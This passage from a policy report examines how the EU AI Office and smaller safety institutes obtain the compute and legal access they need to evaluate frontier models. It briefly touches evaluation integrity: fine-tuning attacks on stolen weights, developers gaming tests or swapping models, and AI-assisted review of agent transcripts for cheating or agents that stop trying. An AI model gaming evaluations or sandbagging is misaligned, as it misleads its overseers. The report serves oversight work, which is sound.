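*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began, sets out what access can include. The Commission can ask for access to the ordinary interface, the source code, the weights or the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The access can be as broad as what the developer's employees have.

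Several of these provisions deal with problems that AISI and CAISI face when they test models on developers' servers, such as rate limits. The Commission can specify minimum "performance, latency and throughput" in its decision. The 780-attempt hacking evaluation described earlier needs about 5.4 million tokens per minute to finish in ten days. AISI depends on the developer to allow that rate, whereas the Commission can require it in a legally binding decision.

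A developer can also record the test questions. The Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. This helps, but the questions still pass through the developer's machines, and the Office would need technical checks or an inspection to be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

Access to weights and to the running system might also let the Office run fine-tuning attacks on closed models. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it requires access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, so the Office could argue that it needs to retrain a model to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights. It could ask the developer to provide the chips for this too, and a large developer could easily spare the 168 or more needed for a trillion-parameter model.

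In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage. The American government has no such power under its voluntary testing framework. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

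### How much testing is proportionate

EU law limits these demands through the principle of proportionality. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a paper by AI Office staff and outside researchers writing in a personal capacity, explain how it might apply to tests that the Act requires developers to carry out. An evaluation has to meet three conditions:

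- It is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation would be at least as informative and less of a burden.
- It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

Compute counts as part of the burden on the developer, along with staff time, disruption to the service and access to sensitive parts of the model. If two hacking tests would be equally informative, the regulator has to choose the less burdensome one.

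Mougan and colleagues compare three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It shows the model the section of code that contains a deliberately planted flaw, so a model that still fails is probably not dangerous. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but the tester has to set up several systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most to run. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and use the others only if the model does well.

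This saves compute, but AISI's budget experiments suggest that if a regulator set a low token limit to spare the developer, it could clear a dangerous model at the first stage.

The burden also depends on the size of the company. In the earlier estimate, the 780-attempt evaluation took 1,440 GPU-hours on a trillion-parameter model. A developer with a million chips has that many GPU-hours available in about five seconds. A start-up with a hundred chips would need its whole capacity for more than half a day, which would be a real expense. Large developers will find it hard to object to the compute alone, and are more likely to object to handing over weights or employee-level access.

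### The €9.08 million tender

In 2025 the Office invited bids for technical help with monitoring and evaluating general-purpose models. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000, divided into six lots. A procurement consultant's post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the value of each. The yearly figures assume that every contract lasts three years, as the two described below do:

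| Lot | Subject | Value | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million | €600,000 |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.00 million | €667,000 |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.80 million | €600,000 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | €400,000 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million | €400,000 |
| 6 | Interface for testing agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 |
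| | Total | €9.08 million | €3.03 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets out similar duties for the five contractors working on specific risks. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability would be worrying. They build new tests that stay private to the Commission, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. They brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. On request, they carry out larger studies, such as red-teaming or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

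FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and its subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

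Technopolis Group, a policy research company, won the sociotechnical lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), the work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. The group will design risk models, tests and a "technical compliance toolkit".

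### What the contracts can pay for

The average lot is worth €1.51 million, or about €504,000 a year, which is $580,000 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. If a contractor spent all of it on tokens and nothing on the people who build the tests, it could run eight of the $71,000 hacking evaluations a year, or one and a half at the flat price of $390,000.

Most of the money will have to go to staff. IFP assumes that an American technical employee costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, an average lot's $580,000 a year would pay for fewer than two people, though European salaries are often lower. IFP's plan for an equipped CAISI would spend just under 7% of its total budget on compute. The same share of an average lot would be about $39,000 a year, roughly half the cost of one large evaluation.

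The contracts therefore mainly provide expertise and test designs. They can cover question-and-answer tests and small agent trials, but long hacking evaluations of every important model would need free access from developers, an order from the Commission or more money.

The notice doesn't specify who pays for the use of models in the five lots on specific risks. The sixth lot covers software, "Cloud infrastructure support" and a method for running complex agent tests, so its contractor will presumably help set up servers for the agents' tools and simulated networks rather than the chips that run the models.

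The shared interface should also save work. Without one, each contractor would have to connect its own tests to every new model, and the Office might get five sets of results that it couldn't easily compare. AISI has already published much of the software the contractor needs for the interface, including Inspect.

Contractors may not be independent of the developers whose models they test. SecureBio (2026) announced that this was its second large government contract for biological tests, after one from CAISI, and it had also worked with OpenAI on the tests of gpt-oss-120b. Few organisations have this valuable experience, and many of those that do also work for developers.

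When the European Commission appoints experts to carry out an evaluation for it, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as any shared staff and resources. Relying on free computing credits from the company under investigation might therefore count against an expert. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude anyone, and a contractor can build tests for the AI Office without being appointed as an expert.

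### The Office's own testers

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI, which has no laws to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

The European Commission plans to hire about 40 more people for enforcement in 2027, if the budget allows. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) seeks technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so only some of the 40 will be testers. Their first contracts last one year and may be extended to six. The technology specialists' duties may include "executing model and system evaluations", which suggests the Office doesn't intend to leave all its testing to contractors.

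The Commission also wants specialists in AI chips and data centres, in protecting model weights, and in confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves. The Office would need these specialists to use its widest powers. If it received a copy of a frontier model's weights, theft of the weights from its servers could do more harm than the developer had done. Examining the weights on the developer's premises or in a sealed part of its systems would be safer.

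### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

The EU helps pay for supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership with participating countries that has deployed 12 of them. One, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same type. At $3 per GPU-hour, one percent of JUPITER's time would be worth $6.3 million a year, nearly twice what the tender pays all its contractors together.

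Public-sector users can apply for time on these machines through EuroHPC's access calls, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). As a public body in a participating country, the AI Office seems to qualify, and its research partners could also apply. But the calls support scientific research and new applications, and an enforcement case doesn't fit neatly under either. There is no sign that the AI Office has a reserved share like AISI's on AIRR.

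Applying for compute through a call would also suit only part of the Office's work. The Office could plan a study of safeguards on open-weight models months in advance, but not a test of a model that a developer has just released. As on Isambard-AI, confidential evidence would need a protected area.

The EU plans up to seven AI gigafactories, which would add much more capacity. Each must have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI factories, centres that combine supercomputers with help for companies. Companies will lead the groups that build and run the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and several member states will buy computing time for public and private users.

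EuroHPC opened its call for AI gigafactory consortia on 30 July 2026 with an original deadline of 12 November. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the current deadlines are 4 February 2027 for the first lot and 3 December 2026 for the second. EuroHPC extended the first lot's deadline to let member states complete their budget procedures and commit their share of the money.

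EuroHPC had expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Even on that schedule, some might not open until the second half of 2028, just as the Office's contractors are finishing. The later deadline could delay the openings further. Most of the public money also depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

The call lists public authorities among the intended users, so the AI Office could probably use some of the computing time that EuroHPC buys. However, EuroHPC's announcement doesn't mention the Office and emphasizes start-ups and smaller companies. A conflict of interest is also possible, because a group running a gigafactory could include an AI developer that the Office supervises.

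| Source of compute | What the rules allow | What is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The Commission can order access and set a minimum speed | No public order yet |
| Closed models' weights | The Commission can order access | No public order yet |
| Contractors' cloud servers | The Commission can buy the service | One lot of the tender includes cloud support |
| EuroHPC supercomputers | Public-sector users can apply | No known share for the Office |
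| AI gigafactories | Public authorities can be users | EuroHPC has not chosen the winners |

### Can legal access replace compute?

A regulator with legal access to a closed model can test it without most of the chips it would otherwise need, because the developer already has the model running and can easily spare a few dozen chips. The Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. The Office can read those results first and then focus on the gaps.

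A regulator still has to know which tests to ask for. A developer can comply with a request by correctly running a weak test of a model's hacking ability and reporting a low score. The Office can recognise a weak test only if its staff or contractors have built similar ones and seen how much the score changes with the tools and token budget given to the model. They need models to practise on before a case arises. Open-weight models are good for this, but somebody has to pay for the chips to run them.

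Checking the results also takes compute. If each attempt produced about 5 million tokens of new text, as in the caching example, 780 attempts would produce 3.9 billion tokens of commands, output and reasoning. That is far too much for 36 people to read, but the Office could use an AI model to check the text for cheating, broken tools and signs that the agent had stopped trying.

It would be unwise to use a model from the company under investigation. Suppose the Office used an open-weight model that needs 50 billion parameters per token:

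2 × (5 × 10^10 parameters) × (3.9 × 10^9 tokens) = 3.9 × 10^20 operations

At the chip speed assumed earlier, this takes about 270 GPU-hours, or $800 at $3 each. 16 rented chips could do the basic check in less than a day, though long records take more compute and the Office would probably want several passes. The Office needs some compute that no developer controls, but far less than it would need to run the whole evaluation itself.

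The AI Office can also repeat a sample of the developer's tests. If the developer ran 780 attempts, the Office could rerun 50 through its own software, with the developer's logging switched off, and compare the success rates. If the developer reported 5% and the Office found 20%, sampling error alone would rarely produce such a gap, and the Office could demand an explanation. With only 50 attempts, a difference between 5% and 8% could easily be due to chance.

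The law gives the developer a reason to be honest about which model it has connected, because the EU can fine a company that supplies misleading information. CAISI and AISI can only stop working with a company that swaps in a weaker version. Someone still has to discover the swap, and a few suspicious results may not be enough to prove it.

Legal access is least useful for open-weight models, which the Office can download and test on rented chips, as CAISI does. The developer may not host the published version, and a small Chinese company with no business in Europe may ignore the Commission.

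Legal access doesn't provide compute for independent research either. The Office could hardly use Article 92 to make a developer train several new models, as Deep Ignorance did, to test whether a safeguard works in general. It would need research funding or a substantial allocation on a public supercomputer for that.

Finally, the developer must be able to comply. If, during an EU evaluation, the American government issued another order like June's ban on foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the developer would face conflicting orders from the US and the EU. The Commission could fine the company or restrict its sales in Europe, but neither measure would give it the test results.

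### Canada, Japan and Australia

Smaller institutes have neither the Commission's legal powers nor AISI's budget. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is about US$7 million a year, roughly half of CAISI's funding in fiscal 2026.

More than half of the Canadian money, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR, the research organisation that also takes part in AISI's Alignment Project. CIFAR runs a programme of independent research, mostly by academics. This leaves C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for the institute's other work, including projects the government chooses itself.

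CIFAR's share is about US$3.9 million a year. If it spent a tenth of that on rented chips, it would get 130,000 GPU-hours, enough to train eight models like those in Deep Ignorance. That much compute is useful for academic research, but it would cover only a small part of testing every new frontier model with large token budgets.

Canadian researchers can also use public machines. The national AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto have computing clusters for AI research, and academics can apply for time on others through the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. The government has also promised up to C$2 billion for AI computing, forty times the safety institute's five-year budget. Much of that is for companies and researchers in general, and there is no sign that the institute is guaranteed a share.

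Funding CIFAR has the advantage that academics can bring their own allocations of public compute to a project. The government's own testers benefit less, because a professor's allocation is for a particular research project and the government can't simply redirect it when a developer releases a dangerous model.

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cybersecurity. It coordinates several ministries and research organisations and has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming. One of its partners, the research institute AIST, runs ABCI, a public AI supercomputer with about 6,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The partnership may give the Japanese institute access to substantial compute, but does not guarantee it an allocation.

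Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and set aside A$29.9 million to establish it. In May 2026 it agreed with AISI to collaborate on good evaluation practice and share research findings. Such an agreement may be more useful to a new institute than a small cluster, because the institute can learn from tests it lacks the resources to repeat.

AISI's free software also helps small institutes, which can use it without hiring a large engineering team. In June 2026, AISI began publishing parts of the system behind its own evaluations, in addition to Inspect. Small institutes still have to pay for the model's tokens and for the servers where the agents run.

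### A joint test of agents

Institutes in the international network also run tests together. In July 2025 AISI announced the results of a joint exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and AISI led the cybersecurity work. Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea, France, Kenya and the European Commission also took part.

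The participants used public benchmarks and both open-weight and closed models. They could host the open-weight models themselves, but the closed models ran on servers that the developers or their cloud partners controlled.

In the work on leaks and fraud, different sites tested the agents in different languages. This division is sensible because an institute in Kenya or Japan can judge answers that a British tester could not read, but it makes scores harder to compare. A lower score in Japanese could mean that the model is worse in Japanese, the translated task is harder, or the reviewers marked the answers differently.

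The exercise focused mainly on how to test agents rather than on which model was best. Shared methods let small institutes compare results and avoid repeating each other's mistakes, but they don't remove the cost of running a long test. Ten institutes that each attempt a task once can pool their results into ten attempts, but only if they use the same model version, tools and token budget.
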